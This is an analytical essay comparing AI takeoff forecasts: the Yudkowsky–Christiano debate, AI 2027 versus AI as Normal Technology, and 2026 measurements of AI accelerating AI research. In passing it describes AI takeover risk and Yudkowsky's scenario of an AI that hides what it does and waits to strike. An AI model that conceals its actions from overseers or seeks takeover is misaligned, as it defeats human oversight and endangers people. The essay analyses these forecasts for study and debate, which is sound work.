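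| Christiano: a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build and almost as valuable | Yudkowsky: an AI that can hide 95 percent of what it does will wait, and one that can hide everything will strike | Weaker AI may give little warning |
| Christiano: when a lot of money is at stake, many people are already working on the problem | Yudkowsky: inventors often succeed off to one side, as the Wright brothers did | A neglected method could bring a jump, possibly an early one |

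Yudkowsky came close to running the check himself. He asked Christiano whether it was a "load-bearing assumption" that the research leading to world-changing AI would be in the mainstream rather than in a neglected area. Christiano said that something like it definitely was. He said big applications that came from clever insights in fields where few people work would count against it. Such applications are an indicator in the analysts' sense, although Christiano gave no threshold or deadline.

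Yudkowsky's conclusion depends less on the premise about regulation than the amount of argument over it suggests. He wrote that even if weak AI somehow doubled the world economy over four years first, everyone would still die afterward. His forecast of slow growth could therefore be wrong without changing his conclusion.

Past technologies give some idea of how often jumps occur, but people disagree about what they imply for AI. Nuño Sempere, commenting on the conversations, estimated that 24 percent of technologies had a large discontinuity. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought the starting estimate for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5 percent. Nuclear weapons rested on entirely new physics, and Shah saw nothing comparable ahead for AI. He also argued that people had been working on AI for 60 years and had probably found the easy improvements. Finally, he thought a jump right around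 human-level ability was less likely than a jump somewhere along the way, because it is a more specific event.

### Ten statements, sorted

The next table classifies ten central statements as being about timing, duration, discontinuity or kind. The classification is again an interpretation, and the last column gives the most defensible alternative.

| Statement | Sorted as | A second reader might say |
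|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 2008: machine intelligence will probably appear within a century | Timing | Timing |
| Hanson, 2008: AI will develop through many inventions over decades or longer | Duration | Kind |
| Hanson, 2008: the chance that a single AI suddenly becomes overwhelmingly powerful is below 1 percent | Discontinuity | None, since it is partly about who holds power |
| Yudkowsky, 2008: AI will go from human-like to vastly superhuman in hours to a few years | Duration | Duration |
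| Yudkowsky, 2021: an AI with access to its own code can improve itself as people never could | Kind | Kind |
| Yudkowsky, 2021: general intelligence starts working once enough pieces come together | Discontinuity | Kind |
| Yudkowsky, 2021: the economy grows at about 5 percent a year until AI suddenly kills everyone | None | Discontinuity |
| Christiano, 2018: AI that is mediocre at self-improvement comes before AI that is great at it | Discontinuity | Duration |
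| Christiano, 2021: AI gradually takes over AI research, and each doubling of its pace comes sooner | Kind | Duration |
| Christiano, 2021: the forecast was wrong if AI is building on the scale of stars by 2025 | Timing | Kind |

Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed about the kind of change, in the sense used here. Both expected AI to take over the work of improving AI, and progress to speed up as a result. They disagreed about whether AI's abilities would jump and how long the period of rapid progress would last. Hanson is harder to place because he also expected growth to speed up enormously, but through feedback in the whole economy, where better machines help improve many other things.

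Readers are most likely to disagree about how to classify the statement about the core of general intelligence. Under the definition used here, it concerns a jump, because human researchers could find the last missing piece and the curve would jump without any change in who does the research. But Yudkowsky also seems to think general intelligence is a different sort of thing from the pattern-learning of existing neural networks, and most people would call that a difference in kind. Shah suspected that this belief played the role that new physics did for nuclear weapons, and said that something like this felt like a crux. A reader who reclassifies just this statement as one about a difference in kind can fairly describe the 2021 debate as a dispute about the nature of intelligence.

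Yudkowsky's remark about the economy doesn't fit any of the four questions until someone chooses whether the curve is economic output or AI's abilities. For output, it describes a discontinuity, with flat growth followed by a sudden end. For AI's abilities, it fits either a slow climb or a leap, because regulators could be holding back products in both cases. Hanson's 1 percent is for a sudden rise and a single winner together. Someone who expected a sudden rise shared by ten companies would agree with Yudkowsky about the rise and with Hanson about the number of winners.

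In the last row, when takeoff could come depends on how it happens. Christiano explained that star-sized construction projects by 2025 would violate assumptions behind his forecast. He was picturing trillions of dollars of accumulated research before the end, and in 2021 he guessed that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research. Four years seemed too short for investment to grow that much. A smooth takeoff therefore didn't have to be late, but it needed enough time for investment to build up.

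### Whether they disagreed about dates

Yudkowsky unintentionally applied half of the sorting test when he asked whether Christiano's prediction would change if "all hell breaks loose" in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano's prediction stayed the same except in the very early case. Given the same date for human-level AI, the two still disagreed. Christiano expected years in which AI visibly sped up research and earned trillions, while Yudkowsky thought a strange prototype could end the world without any of that.

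The other half of the test, in which both assume the same process and then give a date, can't be completed from what they wrote. A few months after these conversations, Christiano put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 25 percent. Yudkowsky gave no such figure in them, but he drafted a story in which the end begins in 2025 and said that a decade without AGI would surprise him only mildly. When Christiano said that self-driving cars would very likely be in wide use before world-ending AI arrived, Yudkowsky called that a "general timeline difference". So the two probably disagreed somewhat about dates, but settling the date would not have resolved most of the argument.

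### Looking for something to bet on

Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, including progress in translation, computer vision and industrial robots. He complained that Yudkowsky kept saying events would catch people like Christiano off guard without saying which events. Yudkowsky answered that his confident beliefs were about what happens after AI passes a threshold, and that most of the future before then is hard to predict.

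Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find a bet about Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had released that summer. Christiano expected its revenue to start below $10 million a year and then perhaps double annually. Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised by five years of stagnation or by a massive leap within two, and half-seriously offered to bet on "literally anything else but that" against a specific forecast. To bet on whether growth would be smooth or jumpy, they would also have had to define "jumpy". Revenue was a doubtful measure too, because competition can keep it far below a product's value.

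A year of 10 percent growth in the world economy looked more promising to bet on. Christiano thought such a year would very likely come before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to get. But Yudkowsky could never collect, because he would win only if the world ended first.

A further obstacle was that Christiano and Yudkowsky didn't agree on what C(t) should measure, so they couldn't bet on its shape. Christiano wanted to compare how fast AI improved from one year to the next, and Yudkowsky asked what would go on the vertical axis. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls. Yudkowsky thought that would be nice to know but saw no obvious connection with anything important.

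When they did get a number, the disagreement shrank quickly. In November 2021 Yudkowsky suggested that EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from 100,000 frames of play, might flatly falsify Christiano's view. He first supposed that it needed 10 to 100 times less data than earlier programs. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated a factor of about four. Christiano guessed that data efficiency had improved by factors of four and two in the two previous years, so he didn't consider another factor of four unusual.

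Under AI Impacts' formula, a further factor of four is a discontinuity of four months, while a factor of 100 would have been one of almost three and a half years. The earlier factors of four and two amount to three doublings in two years, or 1.5 a year. At that rate, the two doublings in a factor of four would take 16 months, and they took 12. Holden Karnofsky, who was following the exchange, asked why the conversation hadn't stopped once the estimate came down to four. Yudkowsky agreed that it should have, and granted Christiano "a Bayes point" after DeepMind published similar results.

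### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano managed to make competing predictions about only one thing, how AI would do at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for high school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, written in early 2022, Christiano put an 8 percent chance on an AI winning a gold medal by the 2025 contest and 4 percent on one solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of a gold medal at 16 percent or more.

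Yudkowsky thought a gold medal was twice as likely as Christiano did, so he stood to gain one bit of "epistemic credit", a factor of two, if it happened. If it didn't, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92 percent and Yudkowsky had given it 84 percent, a ratio of about 1.1. Someone who had trusted the two equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal, and would still trust them about equally without one.

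Yudkowsky and Christiano were inconsistent about the deadline for their bet. On the page of a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that both had at times said "end of 2025", which differed from having a system ready before that summer's contest. He had initially put the probability of the whole challenge being met below 4 percent, and he raised it after looking at actual problems and the scores needed for a medal.

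No AI had achieved a gold-medal score when Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* appeared shortly before the 2025 contest. That July, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold, so Yudkowsky won the bet. Neither system solved the sixth and hardest problem, which Christiano had given an AI a 4 percent chance of solving.

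Christiano had written that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to about 40 percent, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to perhaps 50 percent. He would raise both because he thought a medal would suggest that takeoff depends more on engineering effort and social conditions than on gradual increases in model size.

The result better supports an update about timing than one about discontinuity. Google DeepMind's system had finished one point short of gold in 2024, a year before AI won the medal. Gold came sooner than forecasters had expected, but an ability can arrive early through fast, continuous progress. To test for discontinuity, Yudkowsky and Christiano would have had to bet on the path of progress, for example on the largest gain in score between consecutive contests. With one contest a year, they would have had only four chances to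 observe a jump before the bet ended.

### Christiano's warning in November 2026

In November 2026, Christiano, for years the best-known advocate of smooth takeoff, said there was a "pretty severe risk" of AI takeover "even over the next 6-12 months" (*Paul Christiano*, interview by Dwarkesh Patel, 2026). He put the risk within a year nearer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. He saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless developers slowed down. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen. A week earlier, in a public lecture in Toronto, he had called takeover a high risk within three years.

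Christiano's forecasts had changed considerably. In 2022 he gave transformative AI a 25 percent chance by 2040. In Patel's 2023 interview, also titled *Paul Christiano*, he gave a 15 percent chance by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040 for AI able to build a shell of solar collectors around a star. The three forecasts use different thresholds, so they aren't directly comparable, but the change is large whichever definition is used.

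His account of the process seems to have changed much less. He told Patel that his main short-term worry was the increasing automation of AI development, which rapidly increases the amount and quality of work going into AI research. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Nichols, 2026) reports that he said in Toronto that AI itself would accelerate progress. He described the same loop to Yudkowsky in 2021, but now expects it sooner. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also finds the outlook remarkably close to what Christiano might have said in 2016, apart from the timing.

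Christiano could revise his date for takeoff and keep his view of how it works, because the two are separate claims. Anyone who took "smooth" to mean "late" would have to conclude that he had changed sides. The evidence that prompted him, including a report on the pace of research inside an AI company, was partly about how takeoff works, so he may also have raised his estimate of the loop's strength.

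In the interview, Christiano said there was very little chance of making the transition "in a way that looks smooth". He had just said that people would probably need to slow the process down, and Mowshowitz takes him to mean that so fast a change would be rough on society however well it went. Read this way, the remark is compatible with AI's abilities rising without a jump, so it need not be a retraction, though it sounds like one.

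A forecast of takeover also depends on more questions than a forecast of superintelligence. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) separates the date when AI gains an ability from the dates when it takes over AI research, when people can no longer change course and when AIs are visibly in charge. Christiano's one in three for superintelligence concerns the first date. His 10 percent for takeover concerns the later ones, which also depend on whether the systems have dangerous goals and whether anybody can stop them. Dividing the 10 percent by the one in three would not give the risk from superintelligence, because only the one in three assumes that developers don't slow down.

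The situation Christiano described gives some support to both him and Yudkowsky. AI was already doing part of AI research before superintelligence existed, as Christiano had predicted. In 2021 Yudkowsky had said that AI doing all AI research sounded like something from after the end of the world, though he never ruled out that it might do some. The economy looks more like Yudkowsky's forecast, because world output was growing at about 3 percent a year, nowhere near fast enough to double in four years. If superintelligence came in 2027 and output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's output-doubling test. It would count as slow if businesses and governments took several years to put the new systems to use.

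The length of the takeoff might not settle the argument. Christiano's example, in which research doubles in speed after six months, then after three more, and so on, takes a year in total. Yudkowsky's range in 2008 was hours to a few years. A one-year takeoff would fit both views. To tell them apart, somebody would need monthly records from inside the companies showing how much each new system sped up research, and whether any one of them added far more than the last.

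## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected AI to take over the work of improving AI, but disagreed about how suddenly this would happen. In the best-known dispute of 2025, *AI 2027* treated that change as deciding almost everything, while *AI as Normal Technology* hardly mentioned it. Many readers took the two essays as fast and slow views of the same event.

### Acceleration inside one company

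*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, follows a fictional American company that trains its AI primarily to do AI research. *AI 2027* uses a multiplier to measure how much AI speeds up the company's progress in algorithms. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much progress in a week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI.

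| Date in the scenario | What the company's AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Helps researchers write code | 1.5 |
| March 2027 | Codes better than any person | 4 |
| June 2027 | Does most of the research | 10 |
| September 2027 | Does AI research better than any person | 50 |

AI 2027's argument is most persuasive where it assumes that the company gains relatively little from an enormous amount of labor. In March 2027 the company runs 200,000 copies of its system, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed. Yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast, because research takes more than coding and experiments need computing power. Better algorithms also account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which grows no faster than before, so improving algorithms 10 times as fast makes overall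 progress only about five times as fast.

Even with these brakes, the company gets from a superhuman coder in March to superintelligence in December. The team estimated how long people alone would need for each step, then shortened the estimate to allow for AI's help. They thought the changes of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. Even five years would be far shorter than the decades factories took to benefit from electricity.

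The title *AI 2027* led many people to think the team had forecast AGI for 2027. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's medians were 2031.

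### Limits outside the laboratory

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote *AI as Normal Technology* for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI's effects to arrive gradually because an invention has to pass through several stages, each with its own speed limit, before it changes much. In slides of the same title for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives the example of a company turning a language model into a code editor, which individuals then use to make simple apps. Software becomes extremely personalized only after people and organizations adapt.

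The best example in "AI as Normal Technology" of how safety can slow learning is self-driving cars. AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. This took more than two decades because a car that is still learning can kill people. Learning about new drugs or economic policies may also require experiments on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies will let AI developers expand such experiments quickly.

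Suppose that scientists developing a drug spend two years thinking and eight years running trials. If AI makes the thinking 100 times as fast, the drug still takes just over eight years. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast. They think benefits and risks come mainly from using AI, and better algorithms don't by themselves shorten trials or secure regulatory approval.

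*AI 2027* is strongest on AI research inside a company, where *AI as Normal Technology* is weakest. Most experiments in AI research run on computers, and a company can start using its new model the day it is ready, so the drug example hardly applies. The reverse is true outside the company, where *AI 2027* has to assume that clever enough systems will get past most obstacles through persuasion or engineering.

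### Disagreement about the present

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project replied that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious users of AI, when the boldest users determine how quickly it is adopted. A hospital adopting a program that predicts sepsis holds meetings, pays millions of dollars and trains its staff, but a doctor who wants to check a treatment plan just asks a chatbot. The team cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

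Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025 with a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Most doctors in the survey used AI, but that included routine uses such as transcribing dictated notes. They also criticize the most popular evidence of rapid adoption, ChatGPT's 100 million users in two months. A year later it apparently had only 200 million, so the early growth mostly showed how many people will try something everyone is talking about. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day.

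Kokotajlo's team don't accept time spent using AI as a measure of its importance, since an official could get a country's tariff rates from a chatbot in one session. The two sides therefore disagree about how fast AI is already spreading, whereas the podcast guests Koçak and colleagues studied rarely disagreed about current facts. This disagreement should be one of the easier parts of the dispute to settle. The two sides would have to agree whether to count people who have tried AI, hours of use, or jobs reorganized around it, and then collect the numbers.

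AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology also disagree about what limits the speed of change. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, so Kokotajlo's team blame the slow progress of self-driving cars on the huge amounts of data that AI needs, and they expect better AI to need less. This is a good argument about driving, but it works less well for drugs, because a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however quickly the AI learns.

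### The search for a near-term disagreement

In July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days at a workshop hosted by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, trying to find near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they failed. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which he, Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen revised until all six accepted it. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

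The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything they can, faster and more cheaply. It then lists eleven points of agreement, five of which are mainly forecasts. The right-hand column of the table is an interpretation.

| What both sides agree on | What still divides them | What the division concerns |
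|---|---|---|
| Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology | The *AI 2027* side thinks it may stop being normal somewhat earlier | Kind |
| Strong AGI developed and deployed within a decade would not be normal | Whether that could happen so soon | Timing |
| AI will probably master most existing benchmarks soon | How much high scores say about real work | Timing and kind |
| Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029, and AI may still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight | Whether developers will fix such failures within about ten years or need much longer | Timing |
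| AI will be at least as important as the internet | Whether something far more important will follow very quickly | Duration and kind |

The other six are mainly about policy. Both sides say nobody has solved the problem of making AI behave as people intend, today's AI must not control critical systems, and developers should be open about safety and let independent auditors check their work. They also want governments to build expertise. They think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, and that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous.

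The workshop is the closest thing to a natural test of whether the two sides disagree about the next few years or only about what comes later. If both expect the same events in the next few years, those events will do little to show who is right. However, the test was small, and failing to find good questions in two days doesn't prove there are none. When the blog Second Thoughts claimed in 2026 that the two views don't diverge until strong AGI arrives, Lifland objected that there would be plenty of earlier evidence for anyone who looked carefully and ran the right experiments. The blogger changed the sentence to say that the views don't diverge "much" before then.

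The same exchange shows why the evidence needs careful interpretation. Kokotajlo's team had checked their scenario and found that events were moving about 65 percent as fast as it predicted, but they gave it a score of only 17 percent on how much AI speeds up AI research. Kokotajlo explained that they had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025, and that the help had since grown about as quickly as they expected. If so, the low score mainly reflects a wrong starting point, which affects the predicted date more than the account of how the process works.

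### The sorting test applied

None of the six ran the exercise of fixing the date and then the process, so what follows applies it to what they wrote.

If strong AGI exists and people are using it by 2035, both sides say the world would not be normal, and Narayanan and Kapoor add that their own view would have failed or stopped being useful. If nobody can build strong AGI without decades of practice in the real world, Narayanan and Kapoor would expect it to arrive late. Kokotajlo's team haven't said what they would expect in that case, but their models include AI's need for data as an input, and a large enough value would presumably give a late date too.

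On this reading, the two sides agree in both halves of the exercise, like the two forecasters who expected human-level AI in 2032 and 2055. Their one disagreement, which determines both the date and the process, is whether a company can build strong AGI mostly inside its own data centers or only through a long exchange with the outside world.

The result changes if the agreed date is later. Suppose strong AGI arrives in 2065 after forty years of gradual progress. Narayanan and Kapoor think their framework could still be useful along the way, though they consider the endpoint too far off to foresee. Kokotajlo's team say a long wait would only leave the problem to their children, who would still face machines as capable as the brightest people, many times faster and easy to copy. Even when both sides assume 2065, then, they disagree about what kind of change it would be. An early date hides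 this disagreement because Narayanan and Kapoor have already conceded that such a date would prove them wrong. The exercise should therefore include at least one date that each side finds plausible.

### AGI as a property of a system and its surroundings

In the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor say that AGI, however one defines it, is "a joint property of the system and its environment". Suppose a company finishes a system in 2030 and never changes it again. The system can do 95 percent of office tasks in a firm that has reorganized its records and work around AI, but only 60 percent in an ordinary firm, where half of what people know isn't in any files. If AGI means doing 90 percent of these tasks, the system is AGI in the first firm but not in the second. If most firms have reorganized by 2050, someone who asks what the system can do under good conditions would date AGI to 2030, while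 someone who asks what it can do in a typical firm would date it to 2050.

Under the 2050 definition, adoption has to happen before AGI exists. Much of the economic change will therefore have happened by the time anyone can say that AGI has arrived, so asking how long after AGI the economy will change loses most of its meaning. A forecast of when AGI will arrive also can't be separated from a claim that adoption will be slow, because the date depends on how quickly adoption happens.

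Forecasters can undo part of this by giving two dates, one for when a system passes in the best available surroundings and one for when it passes in ordinary ones. But Narayanan and Kapoor also make a causal claim that two dates don't address. They think developers will not produce strong AGI in the laboratory, for example by making language models larger, because a system has to learn from real-world feedback, which comes at its own pace. If they are right, even the first date depends on how quickly people adopt AI in their work.

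The causal claim doesn't follow from the definition. A person's ability to work as a surgeon also depends on having an operating room, but that doesn't show how long surgeons need to train. Someone could accept that AGI depends on its surroundings and still think a company could build it in simulated offices within five years. Researchers could test the causal claim by comparing how systems trained only in simulations and systems that also learned from use perform in workplaces new to both.

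### Kind, timing and words

Kokotajlo's team complain that they could never get Narayanan and Kapoor to name a date for transformative AI. The team guessed 50 to 100 years, based on a comparison the two had made between the industrial revolution and electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that detailed scenarios for 2035 or 2045 make sense only within the Kokotajlo team's worldview, and that people might not know AGI had been built even after it happened.

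Narayanan and Kapoor indirectly commit to a timeline for strong AGI. In the joint statement, they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Strong AGI, as the statement defines it, would do virtually everything at least as well as the best people, so they in effect expect none before about 2075. By the time of the statement, the other side's medians had moved to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen, all at least 40 years earlier.

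The word "AGI" explains little of this gap because both sides signed the same definition, though they may read it differently because of the claim about surroundings. The word "normal" causes more confusion. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee that chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to AI, and asks what is normal about that. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. Part of the dispute is therefore about what people should do, which dates and growth curves can't settle.

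Only a few of the 40 years seem to be purely about timing. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen share an account of the process, but their medians differ by five years. Between April and November 2025, each pushed his median back by two to four years without changing that account. Differences of this size can come from reading the same trends differently. The rest of the gap seems to follow from the disagreement over whether progress depends mainly on what happens inside AI companies. This is a rough judgment, because Narayanan and Kapoor give no probabilities from which to calculate shares.

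Both sides describe AI progress as continuous. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that automation would gradually take a larger role in AI research, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. Kokotajlo's team agreed, saying there are "no discontinuities in our model", only curves that become extremely steep. The two sides disagree more sharply about the kind of change society will undergo than about the kind of change in AI's abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor thought in 2025 that AI was nowhere near improving itself, but their main argument was about the economic effects.

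### The agreed forecasts in 2026

All six expected that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to "independently discover new science". The forecast already looks wrong, a little over two years before that date. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). In October the company posted 722 manuscripts by another model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). The three manuscripts it withdrew the next day had a sign error.

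The six could still defend the forecast by relying on the word "independently", because people still choose the problems. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that people gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) notes that humans still select research goals at AI companies. But a doctoral student who solves a problem a supervisor suggested has still made a discovery. The forecast can be defended only if independence includes choosing the question, or if mathematics doesn't count as science. An indicator written to an intelligence analyst's standards should have specified both points, and the statement doesn't address either.

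These results count more against the agreed date than against Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the process. A proof doesn't have to be tested on patients or roads, and a computer can often check it, so mathematics is closer to chess than to driving, and their argument allows for rapid progress there. They would find it much harder to explain a series of new drugs or materials that AI had found and tested in a year or two.

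The forecast about benchmarks is doing better. The six thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat experts on every test the leading companies were then reporting, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. The best score on that exam was 8 percent in early 2025, and Anthropic reports 74 percent in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). But the six called this only "possible", so almost no result could have proved them wrong.

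Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Kokotajlo's team rejected this forecast, seeing no reason for AI's abilities to stop at the human level. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This result favors Kokotajlo's team, though it isn't a perfect test because a donation isn't always against the giver's interests.

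When opponents agree on a claim, neither side will attack it, but their agreement is good evidence that the claim is accurate only if they would have made different mistakes. The two sides had different reasons for the same forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor thought strong AGI was a long way off, while Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accepted the forecast "only barely". But both sides seem to have assumed that AI would have to be close to strong AGI before it could make discoveries, and because they shared this assumption, neither had a reason to question it. The American agencies that agreed about Iraq's nuclear program also had different reasons, and they were wrong too.

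### A middle ground

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that it is surprisingly hard to find a position between the two essays. Each is a coherent worldview, they wrote, and someone who mixes them may contradict himself. They also said that Alexander's criticism in particular talked past them. He treated recursive self-improvement as the crux, but they didn't, because they thought AI couldn't remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. In a footnote, they conceded that they were more likely to be wrong about everything if AI did achieve recursive self-improvement.

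Mixed positions can be consistent, however. Davidson, for example, expected about three years of rapid progress in AI's abilities and about ten years of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning applies to people who borrow a conclusion from one essay without its supporting premise, such as those who expect AI to transform medicine within two years while clinical trials still take eight.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 writing makes more room for positions between the two essays. In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the normal technology framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He still argued that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026)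 announced a research organization called STABL and described its outlook with a chart. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously, and they place many AI executives in the corner where superintelligence sweeps the obstacles away. The chart also allows for any position in between, including ones between the two essays.

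STABL now lists the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the things society needs evidence about. In 2025, this was a crux for AI 2027's side of the debate. If AI companies automate their own research, Kokotajlo's team expect AI abilities to rise extremely fast, and Narayanan and Kapoor have said that their framework would be most likely to fail in that case. Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research therefore matter to both sides, though the two sides would still disagree about how soon faster research would change the world outside the laboratory.

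## The 2026 evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Until autumn 2026, outsiders had little evidence when they argued about how fast research was moving inside AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave them an estimate for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people inside the company for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

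METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind that judgment:

| METR's estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's test scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8) |
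| The same scores under other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The scores come from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

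METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the present speed-up. It is more confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain it. But that computing power was presumably still growing at about its old rate, and nobody has yet shown that research would keep its new pace, let alone accelerate, if computing power stopped growing.

METR also thinks causes other than AI probably helped to start the speed-up in late 2025. If AI has become the main cause while scores have climbed along a roughly straight line, its growing contribution has been replacing other contributions that faded. That resembles the treadmill trajectory, on which AI takes over the research and the curve doesn't bend. AI can't yet make very important contributions to the core of model training without people, although some researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life". Lorica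 (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

### Judgment and pretraining loss

Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's best-known measure, the length of the tasks that AI can finish, by adding much longer tasks and some that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on the judgment tasks than on coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, was not surprised by the results.

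A weakness like this limits how strong a feedback loop can get. If a tenth of research is judgment that only people can supply, AI can increase the same researchers' output at most tenfold. The loop then stops speeding up until AI learns to make those judgments too.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In METR's other November analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast.

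At the later rate, loss would fall by about 0.12 in nine months, a drop that would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate. Under AI Impacts' formula, that would be a discontinuity of about four and a half years, comparing only the start and end of the period. This would be a large departure from the trend, but less than half the size of what AI Impacts calls substantial.

However, the old trend was unusually slow. Pachocki puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). That improvement took a few months, yet it is slightly larger than the fitted line's total improvement from 2022 to early 2026. OpenAI's models therefore seem to have improved very little on this measure for most of three years, so almost any recovery would look dramatic by comparison.

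Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. It describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks such as science problems and code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Conversely, OpenAI's loss broke from its trend in 2026 while ECI and METR's own capability index did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's tentative hypothesis for this gap is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

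### How the forecasts moved

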